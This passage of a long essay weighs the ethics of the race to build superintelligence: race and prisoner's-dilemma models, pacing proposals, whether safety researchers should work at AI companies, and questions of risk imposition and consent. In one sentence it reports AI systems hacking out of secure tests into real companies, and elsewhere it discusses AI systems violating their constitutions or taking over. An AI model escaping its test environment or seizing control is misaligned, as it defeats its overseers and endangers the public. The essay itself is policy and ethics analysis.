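Anthropic can't be certain of being first, though. With a one-in-three chance, the risk is about 33% if it carries on and 40% if it stops, so the advantage of carrying on shrinks from 20 percentage points to about 7. Stopping might also delay superintelligence, say by six months. If waiting lowers the risk by about 10% a year, that delay would cut the 40% to 38%. If waiting halves the risk every two years, which is a generous reading of Amodei's remarks about extra time, the delay would cut it to 33.6%, and the advantage would almost disappear. A company can use the race to justify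 its work only if it is much safer than its rivals, is likely to win, and doesn't speed up AI development much.

Founders have tended to favor their own companies when judging who is safer. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, that OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and that Anthropic and xAI arose from distrust of OpenAI. All these founders believed that the alternative to their own company was worse, and each time that belief helped to produce another competitor.

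Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that anyone can use this reasoning. A nationalist who wants America to dominate and a worried safety researcher both conclude that the good side should build dangerous AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's effort to lead pushes others to race too, and that by Amodei's own account Anthropic could influence its rivals from second place.

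Häggström says that people who invoke China tend to forget that its leaders are probably no more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That is a fair point and a reason to expect that they would consider an agreement, but it doesn't show that they would stop if America stopped alone.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to better protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

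If all AI development had stopped for six weeks, dangerous capabilities would have arrived about 42 days later. A delay of two and a half days is 6% of that, so in effect other work makes up for the remaining 94%. Much of that work can happen inside Anthropic.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues while the pretraining run waits. The delay would have been longer if Anthropic had stopped this research too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, explain that a company can keep improving its existing models through post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers this way. Staff can also keep inventing better training methods to use as soon as pretraining resumes.

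The figure also covers only the timing of dangerous capabilities, so it leaves out whatever Anthropic gains in security and alignment. One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the delay was a sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another reader's reply implied that it was, because Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

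Lifland expects a larger effect from Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period when AI is automating AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it recurs with every model and slows how quickly each model can speed up work on the next.

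### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation using the standard model, the prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The table shows how one of two companies might rate the possible outcomes.

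| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 85 | 60 |
| **Company races** | 90 | 65 |

The ratings start from the company's own estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 80% if it races alone and 60% if only its rival races. If both race, either may win, so the chance averages 70%, but haste lowers it to 65%. If both slow down, safety researchers have time to raise it to 85%. The company also adds 10 points for the profit and prestige of getting ahead of a rival that has slowed, so racing alone rates 90. Racing therefore rates 5 points higher than slowing down, whatever the rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 65, although both would get 85 if they slowed down.

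Häggström compares such companies to people who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. He calls this anti-social, and says that explaining it by "someone else will" and market incentives doesn't excuse it. He fears that everyone's sensible choices will produce an outcome nobody wants. Such an outcome is nicknamed Moloch, after a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander is now the best-known defender of staying in the race when attempts at a joint pause fail, which is part of what dismays Buterin.

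The table supports Häggström in one respect. Without the 10 points for getting ahead, racing alone is worth 80 and slowing down together is worth 85, so the company would slow down if its rival did. A company that cares only about survival and believes these probabilities isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and only needs to be able to trust its rival to slow down too.

A company with a very high opinion of itself can prefer racing to slowing down together, even if it ignores profit. One of StanislavKrym's readers guessed that Amodei thinks the risk would be below 1% if Anthropic reached superintelligence first. That would raise the 80 to 99, which is enough to make a company prefer racing. But Amodei's support for legal limits on everyone suggests that he is less sure of winning, or of himself, than the reader thinks.

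Some critics want AI companies to stop even if their rivals continue. Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and says it also requires worried employees to quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety. Häggström (2026) accepts the label in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days but has adopted only 14 days on his own. Häggström replies that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it.

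Whether a company should slow down alone depends on how much safer it is than its rival. In the table, slowing down alone lowers the chance of survival from 65% to 60%, so Häggström's principle seems to defeat its own purpose there. But if the company's chance of success were only 62% against the rival's 60%, both racing would give 56% (the average, 61%, minus 5 points for haste). Slowing down alone would still give 60%, so the company should do it even if the rival doesn't. With these assumptions, racing beats stopping alone only for a company at least 10 points safer than its rival. Most of the disagreement over SURA could be about whether Anthropic is that much safer than OpenAI, and neither company is a neutral judge of that.

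### Slowing down on condition that others do

A company can also promise to slow down if its rivals do. If the promise is binding and the others accept it, no company can end up slowing down alone or racing alone. Either they all slow down, which is worth 85 to everyone, or they all race, which is worth 65. This is the idea behind capability restraint, in which developers or their governments coordinate and enforce limits on how far or how fast developers advance AI.

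*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world control how fast automated AI research advances. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it at first, and the list has since grown to 1,386 names, including Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The letter describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally.

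The signatories didn't promise to slow down, even conditionally. Someone who ranked the outcomes as in the table and wished for a way out would sign the letter and go back to work, but so would someone who wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a more modest reason for signing, to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Proposing a joint slowdown is easier when everyone knows that everyone else has considered it. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government got involved.

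The value of a conditional promise to slow down depends on how well companies can check that others have slowed. Anthropic has said that the leading companies would have to join any pause and have a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

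Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss as one measure, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models to an agreed standard. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's loss curve. He warned, however, that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen and colleagues point out that companies could cheat. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have an infinite loss. They still support the proposal as a start, but they think it would need competent auditors or a good deal of trust.

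A company can also pause first and continue the pause only if others join. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one developer stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Suppose resuming after a few months leaves the developer slightly behind, with a 63% chance of a good outcome instead of 65%. The pause is then worth trying if the chance that the rival joins is more than 9% (2 / 22), while a permanent halt would need a chance of more than 20% (5 / 25).

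Irving also disputes the assumption that conditional promises are easier to obtain than a pause. Irving argues that a company that promises to stop when others do must later decide from ambiguous evidence whether they really have, and companies seldom act on such evidence. But a company can start its own pause tomorrow, using its own definition of a pause. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander as saying that he too would prefer a mutual pause that included governments, or failing that, one among the most safety-minded companies. He and Irving disagree mainly about what a company should do before any agreement exists.

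Engineers can also make conditional promises to resign. An engineer who resigns alone may change very little if her employer can replace nine tenths of her work. But if 500 engineers each pledge to resign once 499 others have made the same pledge, none of them resigns alone, and the company will struggle to find 500 replacements at once. An engineer who says quitting is pointless because she is replaceable can't reject the pledge for that reason.

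## Can someone who expects a high risk consistently do safety work at an AI company?

Resigning makes most sense for people who think their own work does harm. Many safety researchers expect a catastrophe but think their work makes it less likely. The most detailed defence of that position is *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. He was joining Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

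He puts a double-digit probability on AI destroying "the entire future of the human species", and thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He also concedes that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive.

Carlsmith also doesn't think any developer has an adequate plan for superintelligence. As he describes it, the plan is to get lucky and find that people can control superintelligence without first making major scientific advances, or else to have AI systems do the research. People would barely know these systems, couldn't easily check them and might not be able to trust them. They also couldn't learn from the most serious failures by trial and error. Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year working out the best version of this plan, and doing so made him more pessimistic.

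Carlsmith concedes so much about the technology, the industry and the company that one reader replied that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". But his conclusion is about one job, so whether he contradicts himself depends on how he reasons from those concessions to that conclusion.

### From humanity's choice to one job

Carlsmith thinks that the direct benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines and economic growth, don't justify the present risk of building it. He believes this is probably true even for a selfish person who cares only about the near future, because she would do better to wait at least a few years for safety research. The only viable kind of justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is therefore that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that people can easily abuse this justification, for example if they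 really just want to be part of the action.

Carlsmith thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow Anthropic or any of its rivals to continue. It doesn't follow that Anthropic should close while the others carry on. Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that a company should act on the policy it wants every company to follow, even if it can't make the others follow it. But he thinks this applies only to developers whose decisions are linked to Anthropic's because they reason in a similar way. Some developers seem determined to race whatever anyone else does, so they would not follow Anthropic's example. He thinks a time may still come when Anthropic should drop out alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

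Next he considers whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He thinks it intensifies the race, brings dangerous systems nearer and may deploy one itself. But a frontier company can also study the most capable models, show the public their alarming behaviour, set an example of good practice and push for regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He concludes that the company is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

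This is the weakest part of his case. He compares the real industry with an imaginary one, and he admits that the comparison should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist. Some might be doing safety research elsewhere. He is also wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He doesn't estimate how much nearer Anthropic has brought superintelligence, or how much good it has done in return.

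He doesn't need to, because he denies that the company's overall effect determines whether he should work there. He says a new employee should, by default, expect to strengthen whatever the institution is already doing, so a harmful company is a bad place to work. But what a particular employee does can outweigh this. Suppose Anthropic's existence adds 5,000 microdooms, and it has 5,000 employees, each of whom adds one on average by making the company more effective. A safety researcher who also adds one this way, but whose research averts three, lowers the risk by two microdooms overall. An employee could also raise the risk while working for a company that lowers it.

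Carlsmith says he knows safety researchers who do good at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful. He also names Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people who seem right to work at Anthropic. He bases this on intuition rather than calculation, and recognises that a job with good effects might still be wrong for other reasons.

Carlsmith is therefore consistent, because he gives reasons for accepting the critic's claim about humanity but rejecting the claim about himself. Someone who puts the risk higher than he does could also accept every step of his argument, even someone as pessimistic as Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and also went to Anthropic. According to a summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, Karnofsky puts roughly even odds on things going well if humanity remains reckless.

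Marks gives a much shorter reason for staying. He hopes his research will make extinction or something similarly bad less likely, which he can do without taking a view on whether Anthropic is good for the world. His expectations seem modest, since he says researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them.

Someone who expects a high risk can consistently do safety work even if he thinks it will probably fail. Suppose his research has a 10% chance of averting 50 microdooms and a 90% chance of only helping Anthropic go faster, which adds one. On average, he averts about four (0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1). This assumes that the side effects of safety work are small, which is the main point his critics dispute.

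### Does writing a constitution for Claude reduce the risk?

Carlsmith raises an objection to his own job. If an AI system ever kills or disempowers humanity, it will most likely be violating its constitution. It is easy to write a rule against taking over the world but hard to build a system that follows it. On this view, he would be refining instructions that the dangerous systems will ignore.

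He has some sympathy with this but gives several replies. A powerful system could also do terrible damage by obeying badly chosen instructions, as in the story of King Midas. Many cases will fall between plain obedience and plain disobedience, and how a system handles them may affect whether it ever tries to take over. The constitution also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. He also thinks his background suits him unusually well to this work.

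These replies show that the job could help, but not that it is the most useful thing Carlsmith could do. He agrees, and says much of his doubt is about whether he could do more good elsewhere. One reader suggested that he lobby for an international treaty instead. If lobbying would do more good, Carlsmith has made a mistake, but he is inconsistent only if he believes it would and has no other reason for taking the job.

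### The case against safety work at AI companies

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, thinks technical safety researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do harm on average. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, argues first that these researchers can't catch up, because while they look for general ways to contain AI models, other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. If this is right, the research achieves nothing, and whether it does good or harm depends only on its side effects.

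The most direct side effect of safety work is that methods for controlling AI also help to sell it, since customers pay more for a model that does what they ask. The 80,000 Hours career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) gives the best-known example, training on human feedback, which has helped developers to control their models but has arguably also sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers the risk overall, but acknowledges that experts disagree sharply about which research does.

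This objection applies more strongly to some safety work than to others. A method that makes a chatbot more pleasant to use will bring in revenue whether or not it would restrain a superintelligence. Protecting a model from theft, or testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, does much less for sales. A researcher can't avoid the problem just by working elsewhere, because a company can use techniques that a university publishes. But leaving does give her more freedom to choose what she works on. Ellen warns that managers can order safety researchers to do work they did not agree to do, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try other roles.

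Safety researchers also make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers, win over politicians and attract customers. Carlsmith accepts that taking the job signals approval, and he trusts Anthropic more than some of its competitors. He wrote his post partly to show how limited his approval is. Its readers will see that, but most people will learn only that someone known for worrying about AI now works at Anthropic.

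On the other hand, a company can't control how these people's reputations affect it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence carried weight because, as The Next Web put it, he was "the person responsible for the work describing its state". Safety researchers give their employer credibility by working there, but those who say such things in public take some of it away.

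Ellen would like people worried about AI safety to withdraw their approval together, and would rather see less talented, more "sketchy-looking" people take the jobs. One reader answered that the companies may build superintelligence with or without safety researchers. He argued that if worried researchers stay away, less skilled and less worried people will replace them, and the companies will still advertise their safety work, only a little less convincingly. His argument is persuasive when one person refuses, but less so when hundreds refuse at once, because a company that could no longer hire respected safety researchers would struggle to keep presenting itself as the careful one.

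Another complaint is that Anthropic takes too many of the best people. Governments, non-profits and other companies also need them, and people who work together for one employer may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise it. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet". He argues that he could not do his job as well anywhere else, but few other safety researchers can say the same. Someone who studies how to detect dangerous abilities, for example, could also work at METR or Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models.

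Finally, the job may change what people believe. Ellen says that long hours among well-paid colleagues make it hard to judge things clearly. Carlsmith points out that he published his main views before he joined Anthropic, so he and others can compare his later views with them. He also plans to keep in touch with people who disagree with the company. But he won't promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might persuade him with good arguments.

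That is reasonable, although someone working at the company may find it hard to tell whether an argument is good or just convenient. He could reduce this problem by asking outsiders to judge any argument that makes staying look better. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice, and warns that a company's staff are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so even honest colleagues will give a newcomer a one-sided picture.

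### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

A stranger objection is that safety work may be dangerous because it succeeds for a while. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher before she falls, so refusing it would be kinder. Similarly, if AI is bound to fail at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure may mean that it happens when AI is more powerful and does more damage.

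A simple model shows when this would be true. Suppose AI passes through three stages, each with a 50% chance of failure without safety measures. A failure at either of the first two would kill thousands of people and end AI development, while a failure at the third would kill everyone. AI has a 25% chance of reaching the third stage, so the risk of extinction is 12.5%.

If safety measures cut the chance of failure to 10% at every stage, AI reaches the third stage 81% of the time, but the risk of extinction falls to about 8%. If the measures work only on weaker systems and leave the chance of failure at the third stage at 50%, the risk of extinction rises to about 40%. The measures reduce the risk of extinction only if they bring the chance of failure at the third stage below about 15%.

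Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures could ever be good enough. The measures depend on fallible people and devices, and they have to be almost perfect, since causing damage takes no precision and a brief lapse would be enough to allow a disaster. But the argument works only if failure is nearly certain. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% doesn't think extinction is certain, though she could still expect a smaller disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues count anything that kills 10,000 people as a failure.

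The model also assumes that a smaller disaster would end AI development. If developers would keep developing AI afterwards, preventing the disaster saves lives and has no downside. Marks reports that AI systems from several developers recently hacked out of secure tests and into real companies. Nobody abandoned AI as a result, but a disaster that killed thousands might well provoke a stronger reaction.

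The three philosophers offer their argument as a puzzle. It is a poor reason to abandon safety research, but a better one to be selective about which research to do. Research that only makes today's models more dependable may remove the small failures that serve as early warnings without preventing the final one, so a researcher who fears extinction should prefer methods that might work on much stronger systems. She should also make sure the public hears about the small failures that do occur.

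### Which jobs 80,000 Hours recommends

The 80,000 Hours review sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated", but its advice about particular jobs is fairly clear. It favours technical safety research, some AI governance work, the design of company rules for releasing models safely, and information security. It says that someone in these jobs may lower the risk even if her employer is making things more dangerous overall, and Carlsmith holds the same view.

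It recommends avoiding most other jobs unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. These jobs include making models more powerful, sales, marketing, fundraising and human resources. A recruiter at Anthropic speeds up the people who work on models, even if she never works on one herself.

80,000 Hours based this advice partly on three surveys of people it regards as experts. The first asked whether readers should be open to jobs that advance AI capabilities. One anonymous respondent quoted in the review argued that one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the field, since about 6,000 people had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. The respondent thought that what this researcher learned could later be worth much more than that to AI safety.

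Even a tiny share in speeding up AI can cause thousands of expected deaths, as in the earlier example of the 10,000 engineers, so this calculation is less reassuring than it sounds. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse almost anything, but does not rule out that it is sometimes right.

80,000 Hours has become more cautious over time. The summary of its original review, published in June 2023 and reposted as *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that "many roles" had a high potential to reduce the risk. The latest major revision, from August 2024, changed this to "some roles". Koehler (2024) explains in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* that events in the intervening year had made 80,000 Hours more concerned. Altman had returned to OpenAI after its board dismissed him. Senior safety researchers had then left the company, reportedly in part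 because their team never received the share of computing power that OpenAI had publicly promised.

Some of the revised advice is now out of date. It suggests that post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training, hastens dangerous AI less than building larger models does. By 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought post-training might be enough to turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Someone who took a post-training job because it seemed relatively harmless has reason to reconsider.

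80,000 Hours is also not entirely independent. It discloses in the review that its largest funder is the organisation Karnofsky co-founded, and that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. These ties are a reason to check the advice against other people's, though the review is not an advertisement for Anthropic.

More recently, 80,000 Hours has told employees of frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Its *What should you do next?* gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some clarifications and commitments. The other two are former employees Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project. So the influence people gain at these companies is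 a reason to work there for a time, but not necessarily to stay.

### What staying commits a person to

A researcher who stays because she hopes to prevent a catastrophe owes the public an honest account of the danger. If she hides what she thinks, she helps her employer look safer than she believes it is, which works against her own aim. Carlsmith commits himself to candour, and before he joined Anthropic he negotiated terms for what he publishes. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his own work there. He can write about everything else, including the risks of AI, without its approval as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he can't write as much or as freely as he wants, he will treat that as "a strong reason to leave". The gap in this arrangement is that Anthropic's approval is required for writing about his work on Claude's constitution, the subject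 on which he will have most to tell the public.

She should also support capability restraint, unless she thinks a particular attempt would backfire. Anyone who uses the race to justify her work has strong reason to want the race stopped.

Carlsmith makes the same commitment, and since joining he has followed it up with *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. The essay argues that if humanity can survive only by slowing AI down, people who oppose every slowdown are in effect planning to die. He thinks governments should forbid a company from taking a meaningful risk of killing everyone until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. He wants the company's evidence to be at least as detailed as what regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight. He admits that international limits could concentrate power dangerously or help authoritarian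 governments catch up, so he doesn't support every proposal. He also rejects the view that safety researchers should drop technical work and campaign only for a halt, because people would still have to use the time gained to learn how to make AI safe.

When Carlsmith announced his move, he had not signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed. Carlsmith said he was unsure what kind of public support such a ban should require, and that he might still sign. His concern is reasonable, though people who wait for a statement with no flaws may never sign one.

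It is harder to decide in advance what would make her leave. Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that her company is more careful than its rivals. She lists some worrying events, such as the company dropping a safety commitment, and thinks each has a 20% chance of happening if the company is more careful and a 60% chance if it isn't. If one of them happens, her confidence should fall to 57%. After a second, independent event, it should fall to 31%, and she may have lost her reason for working there. Without a list, she could find an excuse for each event and still be 80% confident after both.

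One event of this kind has already happened at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a commitment to act unilaterally. Carlsmith had noted in 2025 that companies can revise their voluntary safety policies, especially as competition intensifies. An employee could have good reasons to stay after that, but if she had put such an event on her list, she would at least have to write those reasons down.

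Carlsmith says that if he comes to think the job is a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave. He expects the most likely reason for leaving would be a chance to do better work elsewhere. He names no specific event that would make him leave, apart from limits on his writing, and doesn't say when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race.

When readers asked about such a point, one of them quoted an interview in which Karnofsky was more specific. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask whether a pause might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to stop, or whether people would just laugh and carry on. This approach is sensible, but unclear intentions are probably the most likely case, and there it leaves the decision to people who will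 be under great pressure.

She also needs to be able to afford to leave. Carlsmith promises to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably quit, or see his Anthropic shares lose value. He has accepted the shares for now. A reader objected that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it is judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest is real, but weighed it against the good he could do by giving the money away, as well as his own security, his freedom to choose later work and his family. He said he would keep reconsidering the decision and might give up the shares.

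Another Anthropic employee in the same discussion said that shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friends, status and a stable job influenced them much more. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. A third participant had made a binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity. Such a pledge reduces what a person stands to gain, but doesn't remove the conflict, because a donor also wants the donation to be large. Even people who could easily live without several million dollars may be reluctant to recommend a decision that would cost them that money.

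## Can the work be wrong even if its expected effects are good?

A capabilities researcher might calculate that, in expectation, her work saves more lives than it takes. Many moral theories would still forbid it, because the people who gain may not be the people she endangers. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. A repairman can stop the leak, but he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. The manager can instead release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, while releasing the gas leads to 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

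An extinction risk falls on everybody equally, so nobody is in the repairman's position, but the benefits of AI may be very uneven. Even if AI added 20 years to every life, a child should accept a much smaller risk for them than an old person should. Under an average threshold, the old person's gain can offset the child's loss. If everyone at risk has to gain on balance, the threshold drops to the child's, which was 22% in the earlier example. It drops to zero if even one person would get nothing from AI.

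### A right not to be put at risk

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how large the risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing that risk is itself a violation. If every risk counts, nobody may drive through a town. Nobody may even make toast, as Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), because a toaster can start a fire that kills a neighbour. The alternative is to count only risks above some limit, but Nozick saw no principled way to choose one. People who believe that stealing a single pin violates its owner's rights set no minimum size for harms that are certain to happen, so they have no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability for harms that might happen.

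Some philosophers accept a limit anyway and say that people have a right only against high risks. Smith discusses two cases that challenge this view. In one, a man loads one chamber of one six-chambered revolver out of 100,000, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping stranger. The risk is one in 600,000, but he plainly wrongs the stranger. In the other, a man can dump poison in a pond, which exposes his only neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand risk, or in a river, which exposes each of a million people downstream to a one-in-a-million risk. Dumping it in the river may keep every individual's risk below the limit, but it has a 63% chance of harming somebody.

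A 10% risk of extinction is far above any limit that people would set for ordinary life, so the AI industry as a whole seems to violate a right against high risk. But the risk that one engineer adds can be below the limit. In the earlier example, 10,000 engineers bring the launch forward by a year, which raises a 10% risk by about one percentage point. Each engineer therefore adds about one in a million to the risk of every person on Earth, as the man at the river does to everyone downstream. That amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, before subtracting the lives that an earlier launch saves. Extinction kills everyone or no one, so the chance that somebody dies is also one in a million, and limiting that chance doesn't help here as it did in the river case. The limit therefore has to depend on how many people are at risk.

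The philosopher David McCarthy holds that every risk infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify an infringement. For instance, someone who will die without a stranger's medicine may take it if there is no time to ask. Smith objects that rights are very weak if a wish for toast can outweigh them. On McCarthy's view, the engineer needs a reason strong enough to justify 8 billion small infringements. Curing diseases might be one, but her salary would not be, and Aaronson's answers to the greatest questions would matter little to people who had never wondered about them.

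Good intentions don't excuse her either. McCarthy suggests that Russian roulette is worse than making toast because the gunman intends to impose a risk. Smith replies by imagining a man with a broken toaster who plays the game with 100,000 revolvers because someone has promised him toast. He doesn't want to endanger anyone, but he is hardly better than a man who does. Smith instead considers how abnormal the harm would be, as well as how improbable. A fatal toaster fire requires something abnormal, such as a wiring fault, whereas a loaded gun normally fires when someone pulls the trigger. If Hubinger is right that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, this test counts against AI work, because a catastrophe could be explained without any abnormal malfunction.

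People can also make up for some risks by compensating the victims. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the engineer would have to pay in advance. If everyone wanted $1 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, she would owe $8 billion. The benefits of AI could serve as payment instead, but only to people who receive them.

Hansson looks for a rule that permits traffic but still protects individuals. He proposes that a person may be exposed to a risk if it is part of a system that benefits her and shares its advantages fairly. Requiring only that the risk bring a greater benefit to somebody would let a factory owner poison the neighbours for a large enough profit. Requiring that each risk benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since she gains nothing from most other people's driving, though she does gain from a system in which everyone may drive. The rule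 also covers exchanges of different risks, as when two people each live near a factory that makes what the other one uses.

AI development is not a fair exchange of this kind. A few thousand people expose a farmer in Malawi to a risk of death, and she exposes them to nothing comparable. The exchange could become fairer if she were guaranteed a proper share of the benefits, but nobody has guaranteed her one. Even then, she might be better off with a later, safer launch, so Hansson's rule is a stronger objection to hurrying AI than to ever building it.

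### Consent

Work on AI could be wrong even if its expected effects are good, because it may put people at risk without their consent. In Häggström's analogy, a taxi driver asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. Häggström points out that Altman has asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people whether he may risk their lives. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery also leaves out consent, which a surgeon needs from the patient even for an operation that will probably save her.

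The closest precedent for risking everyone's life is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Physicists on the project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though they wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable", and they went ahead without asking the public. Researchers who publicly put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% can't excuse themselves, as those physicists could, by citing wartime secrecy or a belief that the risk is tiny.

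Extending the surgeon's rule to whole populations leads to a dilemma, which Häggström takes from Hansson. If every affected person must agree, any one of them can veto an activity. You could stop your neighbour from driving, she could stop you from heating your house with coal, and most technological progress would end. If a majority can decide instead, objectors cannot opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

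Häggström accepts that individual consent won't work here and asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and says that now "we have none of this". He thinks AI companies would need such consent even if they could rule out extinction, because their plans would transform everyone's work and the rest of society. The *Statement on Superintelligence* also includes a test of collective consent, which is whether there is "strong public buy-in" for building superintelligence, but it doesn't define how strong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty for a similar purpose, reports that tens of thousands of people signed the statement.

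It is also unclear who should vote. Americans are about 4% of humanity and can't consent for the rest. Children can't vote, though they have the most years to lose. A majority also can't authorise everything. For example, 60% of voters have no right to play Russian roulette with the other 40%. But voters may approve power stations and vaccination programmes that will kill a few of the people who opposed them. A vote is most persuasive when everyone has to live with the same decision, as with superintelligence, and when the benefits also reach the people who lose the vote.

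Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of praising democracy while deploying dangerous technology without the public's consent. Even Carlsmith thinks no private company should impose such a risk. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West want to slow the race down, so the companies can't plausibly claim that the public has silently agreed.

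Consent seems especially important if the people who decide have unusual values. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians, and that some might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AI systems. It cites an estimate by the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. One researcher's estimate is weak evidence, as are the essay's points about who married or lived with whom. But people with ordinary values would have no more right to make this decision for everyone else.

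The best reply is that people who refuse to build AI also impose deaths without consent, since nobody has asked the people who would die during a delay whether they would rather wait. Bostrom describes the choice as between "different risky trajectories". If building AI requires everybody's consent, a pause seems to require it too, and a single dying patient could veto the pause.

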